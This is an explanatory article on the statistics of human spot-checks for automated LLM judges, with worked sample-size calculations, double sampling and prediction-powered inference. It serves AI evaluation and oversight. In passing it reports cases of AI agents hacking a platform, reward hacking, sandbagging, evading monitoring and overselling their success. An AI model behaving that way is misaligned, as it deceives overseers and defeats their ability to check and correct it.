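# How many human checks automated oversight needs as models grow more capable

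## What it means to check an automated judge by hand

An automated judge is an AI model that decides whether another AI model's output passes or fails. Most judges are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers use them to grade answers on benchmarks, to test new models for unsafe behaviour, and to monitor agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A judge can review far more material than people can, but some of its verdicts are wrong, so people check a sample of them by hand. The sample size needed depends mainly on how often the judge errs and in which direction, how often the evaluated model fails, and how much uncertainty the users of the result can accept.

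In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), the evaluated model produces a large number of outputs, N, and the judge gives a verdict on each. People check a much smaller number, n, drawn at random, by giving their own verdicts. An analyst can compare the two verdicts on these n outputs to see where the judge went wrong, but has only the judge's verdict on the rest. This comparison treats the human verdict as correct. When people make mistakes, it measures the judge's agreement with a person rather than its correctness, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

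The question is pressing now because there is so much material to review. When the evaluation group METR investigated how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read them, and warned that it had relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" whose errors it might not have caught. Companies are making similar choices about routine work. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August 2026 survey in which 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let some changes go live on automated evaluation alone, or were building systems to allow it within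 a year. That was down from 75% in July.

### The running case

Suppose a model fails on 10% of its outputs, and a judge flags 90% of the failures and 5% of the good outputs. The figures are illustrative. They are not far from what good judges manage, though: at a 5% false-alarm rate, the best AI auditors that Hall and Thompson tested caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task's grading) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding what a model can do). Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge's verdicts and the truth line up like this:

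| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output fails | 90 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 100 |
| Output is good | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct passes) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The failure rate, θ, is the true share of outputs that fail, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The catch rate, s, is the share of true failures that the judge flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Statisticians call it sensitivity. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good outputs that the judge wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, here 95%. The human share, n/N, is the share of outputs that people check, so it is 5% if they check 50 of these 1,000.

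Both of the judge's rates are calculated along the rows of the table. They are easy to confuse with the share of flags that are correct, which is calculated down a column. Of the 135 outputs that the judge flags, 90 really fail, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. Reviewers who open only the flagged outputs learn this share but learn nothing about the ten failures in the next column, which the judge missed.

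### Why the judge's raw score misleads

The simplest way to report the result is to count the judge's flags. In the running case, the judge flags 135 of 1,000 items, which gives a failure rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 10%. The count is 35 too high because it includes 45 false alarms and leaves out ten failures the judge missed.

The expected raw score follows from the same two rows. A share θ of outputs fail, and the judge flags a fraction s of them. A share 1 − θ are good, and the judge flags a fraction f of those too. So

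expected raw score = θs + (1 − θ)f

With the running figures, this is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135. The raw score overstates the failure rate when false alarms outnumber misses, that is, when (1 − θ)f > θ(1 − s), or equivalently when θ < f / (f + 1 − s). For this judge the threshold is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, and above it the raw score understates the failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for accuracy instead of failure. In its example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is higher.

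Keeping the running judge fixed and changing only the model gives the following:

| True failure rate | Expected raw score | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 90% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 49% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |

The bottom rows matter most for a model that is getting better. Cutting true failures tenfold, from 10% to 1%, lowers the raw score only from 13.5% to 5.85%, and no improvement in the model can push it below 5%, because the judge still flags one good output in twenty. At a 1% failure rate, most of the outputs it flags are fine. Hall and Thompson reach a compatible conclusion from their tests, which is that AI auditors look extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet workable for catching nearly every instance.

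Even a small false-alarm rate can greatly inflate an automated judge's count of rare behaviours. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used Anthropic's Opus 5 to judge 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, and it marked 1.9% of the public ones as severe cases of evading monitoring and 1.8% as severe cases of overselling success. If the judge had a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rate behind a raw 1.9% would be about 1%, and roughly half the flags would be wrong. To guard against this, Transluce, the research group behind the study, spot-checked cases that the judge called severe among 100 random sessions, compared verdicts with a small hand-labelled set, and had a different model argue against every severe finding. On Transluce's own sessions, more than 3,600 for each behaviour, the judge marked only 0.0% and 0.1% as severe, so its false-alarm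 rate there must have been well below 1%. The public sessions may be harder to judge, though, and none of this evidence limits how many severe cases the judge could have missed.

When an automated judge misses violations more often than it wrongly flags acceptable answers, its raw count of violations makes the evaluated model look better than it is. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, three of the four judges (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) erred in this direction in every configuration. For Fanar, the ratio of misses to false alarms was about fourteen to one with one prompt and twenty to one with another, partly because its safety filter stopped it from judging many of the offending cases.

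OpenAI ran into a similar shortfall when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, for broken tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they put the total at 249, or 34.1%. Both counts leave out any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter didn't flag, so 34.1% is better read as a minimum.

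The two kinds of error can also cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 wrong verdicts shifted the reported rate by only four percentage points. The judge in the running example would get the rate exactly right for a model that fails a third of the time, while being wrong about 67 outputs in every 1,000. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that any single verdict is right, and it stops being accurate as soon as the failure rate changes.

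The raw score is still useful, because anyone who knows s and f can use it to solve the formula for θ. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-facing transaction agents, argues for using a measured miss rate to correct the reported score, not just reporting the two side by side. But s and f have to come from human checks.

### Why high agreement does not settle it

Developers often defend a judge by quoting its agreement rate, the share of outputs on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. The judge in the running example agrees with people on 90 + 855 of 1,000 outputs, or 94.5%. A judge that passes everything has an agreement rate only 4.5 points lower, at 90%, because it is right about all 900 good outputs and wrong about all 100 failures. Yet its catch rate and raw score are both zero, however often the model fails. For a model that fails 1% of the time,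 the judge that passes everything even has the higher agreement rate, 99% against just under 95%.

Some real judges are close to that extreme. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. In the running case, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with people about 89% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that passed everything unread.

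*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how little a judge's agreement with people guarantees about its bias. The bias is the judge's false alarms minus its misses, as shares of all outputs, and its disagreement with people is the sum of the two, so the same disagreement rate can come with very different biases. At 94.5% agreement, 55 of every 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The raw score for a model that fails 10% of the time would be 15.5% if all of those were false alarms and 4.5% if all were misses.

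This is worse when comparing models, because the judge's errors can differ from one model to the next. Suppose a second model fails 12% of the time, but in subtler ways, so the same judge catches only 60% of its failures. Its expected raw score is 11.6%, so it appears to beat the model in the running example, which scores 13.5%. Dorner and colleagues show that agreement of r guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 11 points at 94.5%. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so agreement alone would have to exceed 99% for every model in the comparison. Correcting the scores doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a correction using the same error rates for all models can put them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence.

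People checking a judge need to record which way each error went, because a single percentage of matches doesn't show this.

### Bias, variance and confidence intervals

So far, the error in the raw score has been bias, which shifts the score in one direction by the same amount however many outputs the judge scores. Human checks add random error, which depends on which outputs happen to be sampled. If people check 200 random outputs from the running model, they will find 20 failures on average, but one sample might contain 15 and another 24. The variance of an estimate is its average squared distance from its own long-run average. When the estimate is simply the fraction of checked outputs that failed, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. Its square root, the standard error, is about 2.1 percentage points here.

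A 95% confidence interval expresses the scatter as a range. Over many repeated samples, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value 95% of the time. For moderately large samples, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so 20 failures in 200 checks give a failure rate of 10% plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. The margin is half the width of the interval. Here the absolute margin is 4.2 percentage points, and the relative margin is large, at 42% of the failure rate.

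Having the judge score more outputs reduces variance but not bias. If it scores a million outputs, the interval around its raw flag rate shrinks to less than a tenth of a percentage point either side of 13.5%, far from the true rate of 10%. A random sample of human checks is unbiased as long as the people are right, but it gives a noisy estimate because it is small. Most methods for combining the two try to use the judge's large volume of scores to reduce that noise without introducing the judge's bias.

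### How many checks, and what share

"How many human checks does oversight need?" can refer to the number of checks, n, which determines how much time and money the checking takes. It can also refer to the human share, n/N, which is the fraction of the model's activity that a person looks at. People switch between the two meanings, but n can rise while n/N falls.

The precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on how many outputs people check, rather than on the share they check. Two hundred random checks estimate a 10% failure rate about equally well whether they come from 10,000 outputs or a million, though that is 2% of the outputs in the first case and 0.02% in the second. The same is true when human checks are used to correct an automated judge. Lee and colleagues note that once the judge has scored a very large number of outputs, the width of the confidence interval depends only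 on the number of human labels. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and about 200 labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers, are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide.

Suppose a company checks 400 of 10,000 outputs by hand one year. The next year it checks 800 to get a smaller margin of error, but its agents now produce a million outputs. The number of checks has doubled, while the share checked by humans has fallen from 4% to 0.08%. The share can also rise when the number of checks falls. If a developer goes from checking 400 of 10,000 outputs to checking 200 of 2,000, it makes half as many checks, but the share rises from 4% to 10%.

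Which figure matters depends on what the checks are for. Checking a tiny share of outputs can be enough to estimate the failure rate, but not to expect a person to notice a particular bad output. In the running case, a million outputs contain 100,000 failures, and the judge misses 10,000 of them. Checking 200 random outputs by hand would estimate the failure rate to within about four percentage points, but would find, on average, two of the 10,000 failures the judge missed.

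## Setting the precision target and the budget without a judge

How many outputs people need to check depends first on what the audit has to establish. Measuring a 10% failure rate to within two percentage points takes fewer than 900 checks, while showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) uses n* for the number of human checks needed without a judge, and calculates from it how many checks a judge could save. If the judge's verdicts carry no information about the human ones, people still need to check n* outputs, no matter how many the judge scores. Kim adds that there is not yet a widely used method for setting the number of human reviews.

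The right target follows from the decision. The figures below assume 95% confidence and correct human verdicts.

| Decision | Target | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Report or track a common failure | Failure rate to within ±2 points | 864 if the rate is 10% |
| Estimate the total cost or harm from failures | Failure rate to within ±20% of itself | 864 if the rate is 10%, 9,508 if it is 1% |
| Release a model that could fail severely | Failure rate below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956, all clean |
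| Choose between two models | An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 8% | About 3,500 on shared prompts, 6,400 on separate ones |

### A margin in percentage points

The absolute margin is z standard errors, or w = z√(θ(1 − θ)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Solving for n gives

n = z²θ(1 − θ) / w²

In the running case, a margin of two points at 95% confidence needs 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02², or 864 checks. Halving the margin to one point quadruples this to 3,457, because the margin, w, is squared. Raising confidence to 99% at the two-point margin adds far fewer checks, for a total of 1,493. Doing both takes about 5,970.

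The formula needs a value for θ, the rate the audit is meant to estimate. A planner can take one from a small pilot or the previous version of the model, or assume the worst case, 50%, which needs 2,401 checks. A wrong guess has a limited effect on the margin here. If the planner expects 10% and the true rate is 15%, 864 checks give a margin of 2.4 points instead of 2.

An absolute margin suits failures that are fairly common and not too serious individually, such as wrong answers on a benchmark. It stops being useful when the margin is as large as the failure rate. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the formula gives only 95 checks, in which people would find about one failure. The usual interval would then run from −1.0% to 3.1%, which includes impossible negative rates.

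That interval is also too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this standard-error method on simulated data and found that 95% intervals from 100 datapoints contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval. With one failure in 95 checks, the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.7%.

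### A margin relative to the failure rate

Suppose a company wants to know how many customers its model will mislead next month, and the model produces a million outputs a month. At a 1% failure rate, a two-point margin would tell it almost nothing, since the answer could be anywhere from zero to 30,000. It needs a margin that shrinks with the rate. Replacing w with rθ, where r is the relative margin, gives

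n = z²(1 − θ) / (r²θ)

For small θ this grows roughly as 1/θ, the opposite of what happens with an absolute margin:

| True failure rate | Checks for ±2 points | Checks for ±20% of the rate | Failures found in the ±20% audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,401 | 96 | 48 |
| 10% | 864 | 864 | 86 |
| 5% | 456 | 1,825 | 91 |
| 1% | 95 | 9,508 | 95 |

The last column shows why the number of checks grows as failures become rarer. Relative precision depends almost entirely on how many failures people find, and for rare failures a 20% margin requires about 96 of them (z²/r²). Finding that many takes about 9,500 checks when one output in 100 fails, and ten times as many when one in 1,000 does. People who don't know θ can keep checking until they have found about 100 failures, but they can't know in advance how many checks that will take.

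### An upper bound on a rare failure

For severe failures, such as helping someone build a weapon, the exact rate usually matters less than whether it is below some limit. If people check hundreds of outputs and find no failures, the standard-error formula gives a margin of zero, as if the audit had proved that the model never fails.

A better bound comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If a model fails at rate θ, the chance of n independent checks all being clean is (1 − θ)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for θ. The exact answer, which Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive for small medical trials, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms gives a simpler version. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ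 is small, nθ ≈ 3 and

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests. Keeping the chance of finding no failures below 5% takes 299 checks if the true failure rate is 1 in 100, 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the last figure rises to about 46,000.

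Smaller audits can easily miss rare failures. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a clean run on AdvBench supports an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on the failure rate.

One failure among 30,000 checks raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, because the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74. Restoring the original bound would take about 47,400 checks in total, with no second failure. But an auditor who extends the sample only after seeing a failure gives the model a second chance to pass. For a model exactly at the limit, this raises the chance of wrongly passing it from 5% to nearly 8%. The auditor should therefore decide how many failures to allow before starting.

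Allowing no failures requires the fewest checks, but it often rejects good models. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a test that assumes the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and passes the model only if the data rule this out. The test can wrongly pass an unreliable model or reject a reliable one. A model that fails once in 100,000 outputs, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of being rejected for failing at least once in 30,000 checks. Requiring 47,400 checks and allowing one failure lowers that chance to about 8%.

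The same kind of test works for common failures, but it takes more checks when the model's failure rate is closer to the limit. To have an 80% chance of passing, the model in the running case would need about 280 checks with a limit of 15% and about 1,550 with a limit of 12%.

How much one failure should change someone's mind depends on how many failures they expected. Kaur compares pairs of possible failure rates using 520 prompts. A 1% rate would produce about five failures and a 0.5% rate about three, so seeing only one favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, but only by a factor of about 1.5. One reproduced failure is close to decisive against the claim that a model cannot produce a certain output at all, which no number of clean checks could prove.

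A bound also applies only to the kind of output that people sampled. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were over three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. So thirty thousand clean answers to benchmark prompts would be weak evidence about ordinary use, unless there were some other reason to think the prompts resemble real queries.

### A comparison of two models

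Suppose a model fails on 10% of outputs and a new version fails on 8%, and the developer wants to detect the improvement. Measuring each rate to within two points isn't enough, because the errors in the two estimates combine. With 864 checks on each model, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points, larger than the two-point gap.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a gap of δ, which for one answer per prompt from each model comes to

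n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² V / δ²

Here V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single prompt. The first z is 1.96 for a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The second is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If people check the two models on separate random prompts, V is the sum of the two variances, 0.09 + 0.0736. The comparison then needs about 3,210 prompts for each model, or 6,420 checks in total.

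Giving both models the same prompts reduces V, because models tend to struggle with the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V is usually close to the variance of one model. With V at 0.09, the developer needs 1,766 prompts, or 3,532 checks, which is 45% fewer. Two versions of the same model may share even more of their failures. If exactly one of them fails on only 3% of prompts, about 580 prompts are enough. Wang's data all come from tests of whether answers are correct, so the usual reduction could be smaller or larger for safety failures.

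To compare two models' pass/fail verdicts on the same prompts, the developer can use McNemar's test, which is included in the software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). The test counts only the prompts on which one model fails and the other doesn't, and checks whether the split of those failures between the models is too uneven to be plausibly due to chance. The developer therefore has to keep both models' verdicts for each prompt, because their overall failure rates aren't enough to run the test.

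Wang and Miller also recommend collecting several answers to each prompt and averaging the scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that testing both models on the same problems reduces the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to 8, and that averaging reduces it further, to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging works well when a program grades the answers, but when people grade them, each extra answer requires another check, and using that check on a new prompt reduces the error at least as much.

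Comparing two models takes a very large number of checks when failures are rare. 299 checks with no failures can show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, but Kaur calculates that telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one takes about 3,679 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement.

### Why the number of outputs hardly matters

None of these formulas contains N, because a random draw has the same chance of being a failure however large the pool is. The size of the pool matters only when people check a substantial part of it, since they then know part of the answer exactly. The standard correction for this divides the usual sample size, n₀, by 1 + (n₀ − 1)/N. For a two-point margin in the running case, it gives:

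| Outputs (N) | Human checks (n) | Human share (n/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 464 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 796 | 8.0% |
| 100,000 | 857 | 0.86% |
| 1,000,000 | 864 | 0.086% |

When volume grows a thousandfold, the number of checks needed less than doubles, and the share of outputs that humans check falls from almost half to less than one in a thousand. Checking a fixed 5% of outputs therefore makes little statistical sense. It would mean only 50 checks in the first row, which gives a margin of error of about eight points, and 50,000 in the last, far more than are needed for a two-point margin.

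The correction applies only to claims about the outputs already in the pool. Miller treats test questions as a sample from an infinite population of possible questions, which is the better assumption when the audit is meant to predict future behaviour. If people check all 1,000 outputs in the first row, they know the failure rate of that batch exactly, but the model's underlying rate only to within about 1.9 points.

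Similarity between the checked outputs can raise the required number of checks. Ten outputs from one agent session often share a cause of failure, so they provide less information than ten from separate sessions. The usual adjustment multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per group and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same group. With ten outputs per session and a correlation of 0.1, the 864 checks become about 1,640. Miller found a much larger effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions.

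### Why separate estimates need separate budgets

The calculations so far are for estimating a single rate. If an auditor wants the average failure rate over 20 tasks, 864 checks spread across the tasks in proportion to their use are enough. If the auditor wants each task's rate to within two points, and each is near 10%, every task needs its own 864 checks, or about 17,300 in total. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about large benchmarks, which developers often break down into small sub-tasks whose results need separate error bars.

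Splitting a sample makes estimates less precise, as *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, shows. Human reviewers found 13 failures in 360 safety cases, a rate of 3.6% with an interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. Claude accounted for 90 of those cases and three of the failures. Its rate was nearly the same, at 3.3%, but the interval was wider, from 0.7% to 9.4%.

Bounds on rare failures can be split by group in the same way, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can be applied separately to age and gender groups in drug trials. Suppose people check 3,000 outputs, 300 in each of ten equally common languages, and find no failures. The overall failure rate is then below about 0.1%, but the bound for any one language is only 1%. Bringing all ten bounds down to 0.1% would take 30,000 checks with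 no failures. Averaging the ten separate bounds would be a mistake, because it would suggest that the overall rate could be as high as 1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can mislead in this way when people use them in later calculations.

Reporting more numbers also makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. On average, one of 20 separate 95% intervals will miss the true rate. The simplest way to be 95% confident that all 20 contain their true rates is to set each interval at 99.75% confidence, which raises the requirement to about 2,060 checks per task, or 41,000 in total.

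Rankings have the same problem, because nine models can be paired in 36 ways. When Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons. Those three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points. Only the models' total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't run a paired test, which compares models question by question and might have found some of those gaps significant.

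The budget grows with each new model version, because checks on an old version don't measure the new one's failure rate. A developer that releases a version every month and wants a margin of error of two percentage points on each needs about 10,400 checks a year at a 10% failure rate, even if the number of outputs never grows. Reusing old checks would reduce the total, but only by assuming that the new version fails about as often as the old one, which is usually what the audit is meant to test.

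## Combining judge verdicts with human checks

A judge with a badly biased raw score can still reduce the number of human checks, as long as it flags a higher share of failures than of good outputs. In the running case, it cuts the checks needed for a two-point margin from 864 to about 383. The statistician Tenenbein worked out the method, known as double sampling, in 1970. It combines a cheap, fallible classification of many items with an accurate, expensive classification of some of them. *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements* (Swensen, 1988) adapted it to Norwegian labour statistics, where government registers gave a cheap but unreliable record of who was in the labour force, and interviews gave an accurate one for a sample of people.

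### Double sampling

The procedure has four steps:

1. The judge gives a verdict on all N outputs.
2. People check n of them, drawn at random.
3. The analyst calculates the failure rate that people found among the checked outputs the judge had flagged, and separately among those it had passed.
4. The analyst weights each rate by how common that verdict is among all N outputs, and adds the two.

Suppose the judge in the running case scores 10,000 outputs and flags 1,350, or 13.5%. People check 400. On average 54 of those would be flagged outputs, but this sample happens to contain 60. People find 40 failures among the 60 flagged outputs and 4 among the 340 others. The human checks alone therefore give a failure rate of 44/400, or 11%. Double sampling gives

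0.135 × 40/60 + 0.865 × 4/340 = 10.0%

The sample contained a larger share of flagged outputs than the full set of 10,000, and the weights correct for this. The judge's false alarms and misses don't bias the result, because people decide how many outputs in each group really failed.

In large samples, the variance of this estimate is

θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − K)/n + K/N]

where K is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If q is the share of outputs that the judge flags, then

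K = θ(1 − θ)(s − f)² / [q(1 − q)]

K is 0 if the judge flags failures and good outputs equally often, and 1 if it always agrees with people. With K at 0, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, the same as for n human checks without a judge. With K at 1, it is θ(1 − θ)/N, as if people had checked all N outputs. In between, K is the share of the variance that more judge verdicts can reduce, and only more human checks can reduce the rest.

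For the running judge, K is 0.09 × 0.85² / (0.135 × 0.865), or about 0.56. To match the precision of n* checks without a judge, people need to make

n = (1 − K) / (1/n* − K/N)

With n* at 864, this gives:

| Judged outputs (N) | Human checks (n) | Human share (n/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 738 | 74% |
| 2,000 | 504 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 402 | 4.0% |
| 100,000 | 385 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 383 | 0.04% |

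These figures describe the model's underlying failure rate, not just the rate in one batch. Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand verdicts. Going from 10,000 verdicts to a million saves only 19 more human checks.

Tenenbein also showed that if a judge verdict costs a fraction c of what a human check costs, the total cost is lowest when the human share is √[c(1 − K)/K]. With c at 1%, the running case needs 426 checks and about 4,800 verdicts, which together cost as much as 474 human checks. If verdicts cost a tenth as much, the human share falls from 8.9% to 2.8%, but the number of checks falls only from 426 to 397. Double sampling saves money here as long as a verdict costs less than about a fifth as much as a human check.

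### What makes a judge useful

K can be much lower than the agreement rate. The running judge agrees with people on 94.5% of outputs, but its K is 0.56. At the same agreement rate, K would be 0.61 if all the judge's errors were false alarms and 0.42 if they were all misses.

A single miss therefore does more damage than a single false alarm. But the judge in the running example makes 45 false alarms for every 10 misses, so reducing false alarms would help more. Raising its catch rate from 90% to 100% would lower the minimum number of checks from 383 to 298. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would lower the minimum to 174.

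K can also rise if the judge reports its confidence instead of just pass or fail. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three language models classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They used the results, corrected with a limited number of human labels, to estimate differences between groups, such as how much hate speech varied between platforms. For each model and dataset, they compared using the probabilities of all categories with using only the most likely category. Using the probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine comparisons with human correction, but in only five without it.

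The gain depended on the correction. With a simple one, the probabilities reduced the error by 3% to 21%, roughly equivalent to needing 7% to 37% fewer human labels. With a correction that also learned from the human labels how to use the model's output, the reduction was at most 4%. Asking for probabilities takes almost no extra work, so even a small gain is worth having. However, these results are for differences between groups, not failure rates.

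### The minimum number of human checks

If people check outputs at random, the number of checks can't fall below (1 − K)n*, however many verdicts the judge gives. In the running case that is 44% of 864, or 383. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that, in large samples, no unbiased method using the same verdicts and a random sample of checks can do better. Their rule of thumb is that a K of 0.5 halves the human checks and a K of 0.9 cuts them by up to 90%. A judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve them. People can get below the minimum by checking more of the outputs on which the judge is less reliable.

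Kim derives an equivalent formula from the statistics of missing data, treating the outputs that people didn't check as missing human ratings. In Kim's main example, a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge, and K is 0.70. If the judge scores 2,000 items, 65 human reviews are enough. The minimum is 60 however many items the judge scores, so scoring more would save at most five more reviews. A team that can do 100 reviews needs the judge to score only 400 items.

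Additional verdicts save fewer human reviews when the judge is weak. In another of Kim's examples, the target is 100 reviews and the number of judged items doubles from 200 to 400. This lowers the human reviews needed from 33 to 25 when K is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when K is 0.1.

Kim argues that even a modest K reduces the human work, so a judge can be useful without agreeing closely with people. But planners have to estimate K, usually from a pilot sample, and an estimate that is too high leaves the study with too few reviews. Suppose the team in the first example plans on a K of 0.70 and makes its 65 reviews, but the true value is 0.55. Its result will be only as precise as one from 139 reviews without a judge, instead of the 200 it wanted. The result will still be unbiased, and an interval calculated from the actual data will be wider to reflect the lower precision. Kim recommends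 planning with a deliberately low value of K or trying a range of values.

### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers usually combine the two kinds of verdict with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data. They note that for averages it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. For a failure rate, it works as follows:

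1. Calculate the judge's raw score on the outputs that people haven't checked.
2. On the checked outputs, subtract the human failure rate from the judge's flag rate. This estimates the judge's bias.
3. Subtract the bias from the raw score.

In the example above, the judge flagged 13.4% of the 9,600 unchecked outputs. It flagged 15% of the checked ones, of which people failed 11%, so the estimated bias is four points and the corrected failure rate is 9.4%. The 95% interval extends either side of this by

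1.96 × √[Var(judge − human)/n + Var(judge)/N]

where N now counts only the unchecked outputs. Each verdict counts as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so the first variance is small when the judge rarely disagrees with people. The method needs no model of how the judge makes mistakes. It does require people to check a random sample of the outputs in question, and the judge to be independent of that sample. Developers who adjust the judge's prompt until it matches the human checks need other checks for the correction, or they will underestimate the judge's errors.

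The number of labels PPI saves varies a lot between applications. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues counted how many accurate labels they needed to reject a false hypothesis in six scientific applications. Testing whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with PPI and 449 without. For an analysis of health insurance, PPI lowered the number only from 6,653 to 5,569.

Plain PPI gives the judge's verdicts full weight, even when they are mostly noise. In the running case, it needs 516 checks with unlimited judged outputs, 133 more than double sampling. If the model failed only 1% of the time and the judge stayed the same, plain PPI would need almost five times as many checks as human checking alone. In Wang and Li's experiments, correcting the single-category labels this way also gave larger errors than using the human labels alone, for all three models and on both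 the online comments and the protest reports.

To fix this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ, that sets how much the judge's verdicts count. The tuned estimate is

human failure rate + λ × (flag rate on unchecked outputs − flag rate on checked outputs)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The best value, which the analyst can estimate from the data, is the covariance between judge and human verdicts divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts. In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than an estimate from the human checks alone. At a 1% failure rate, where plain PPI was much worse than having no judge, the tuned version would reduce the number of checks by about 13%.

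For pass/fail verdicts, the best λ is almost exactly the difference between the failure rate among flagged outputs and the failure rate among passed ones. In the example, λ is 0.63 and the tuned estimate is 11% + 0.63 × (13.4% − 15%), or 10.0%, the same as double sampling. The match is expected because tuned PPI has the same large-sample variance for yes/no verdicts as the maximum likelihood estimate, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Swensen points out that Tenenbein's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimate. An analyst who only needs a failure rate can therefore use either method. PPI also works for numerical scores, medians and regressions.

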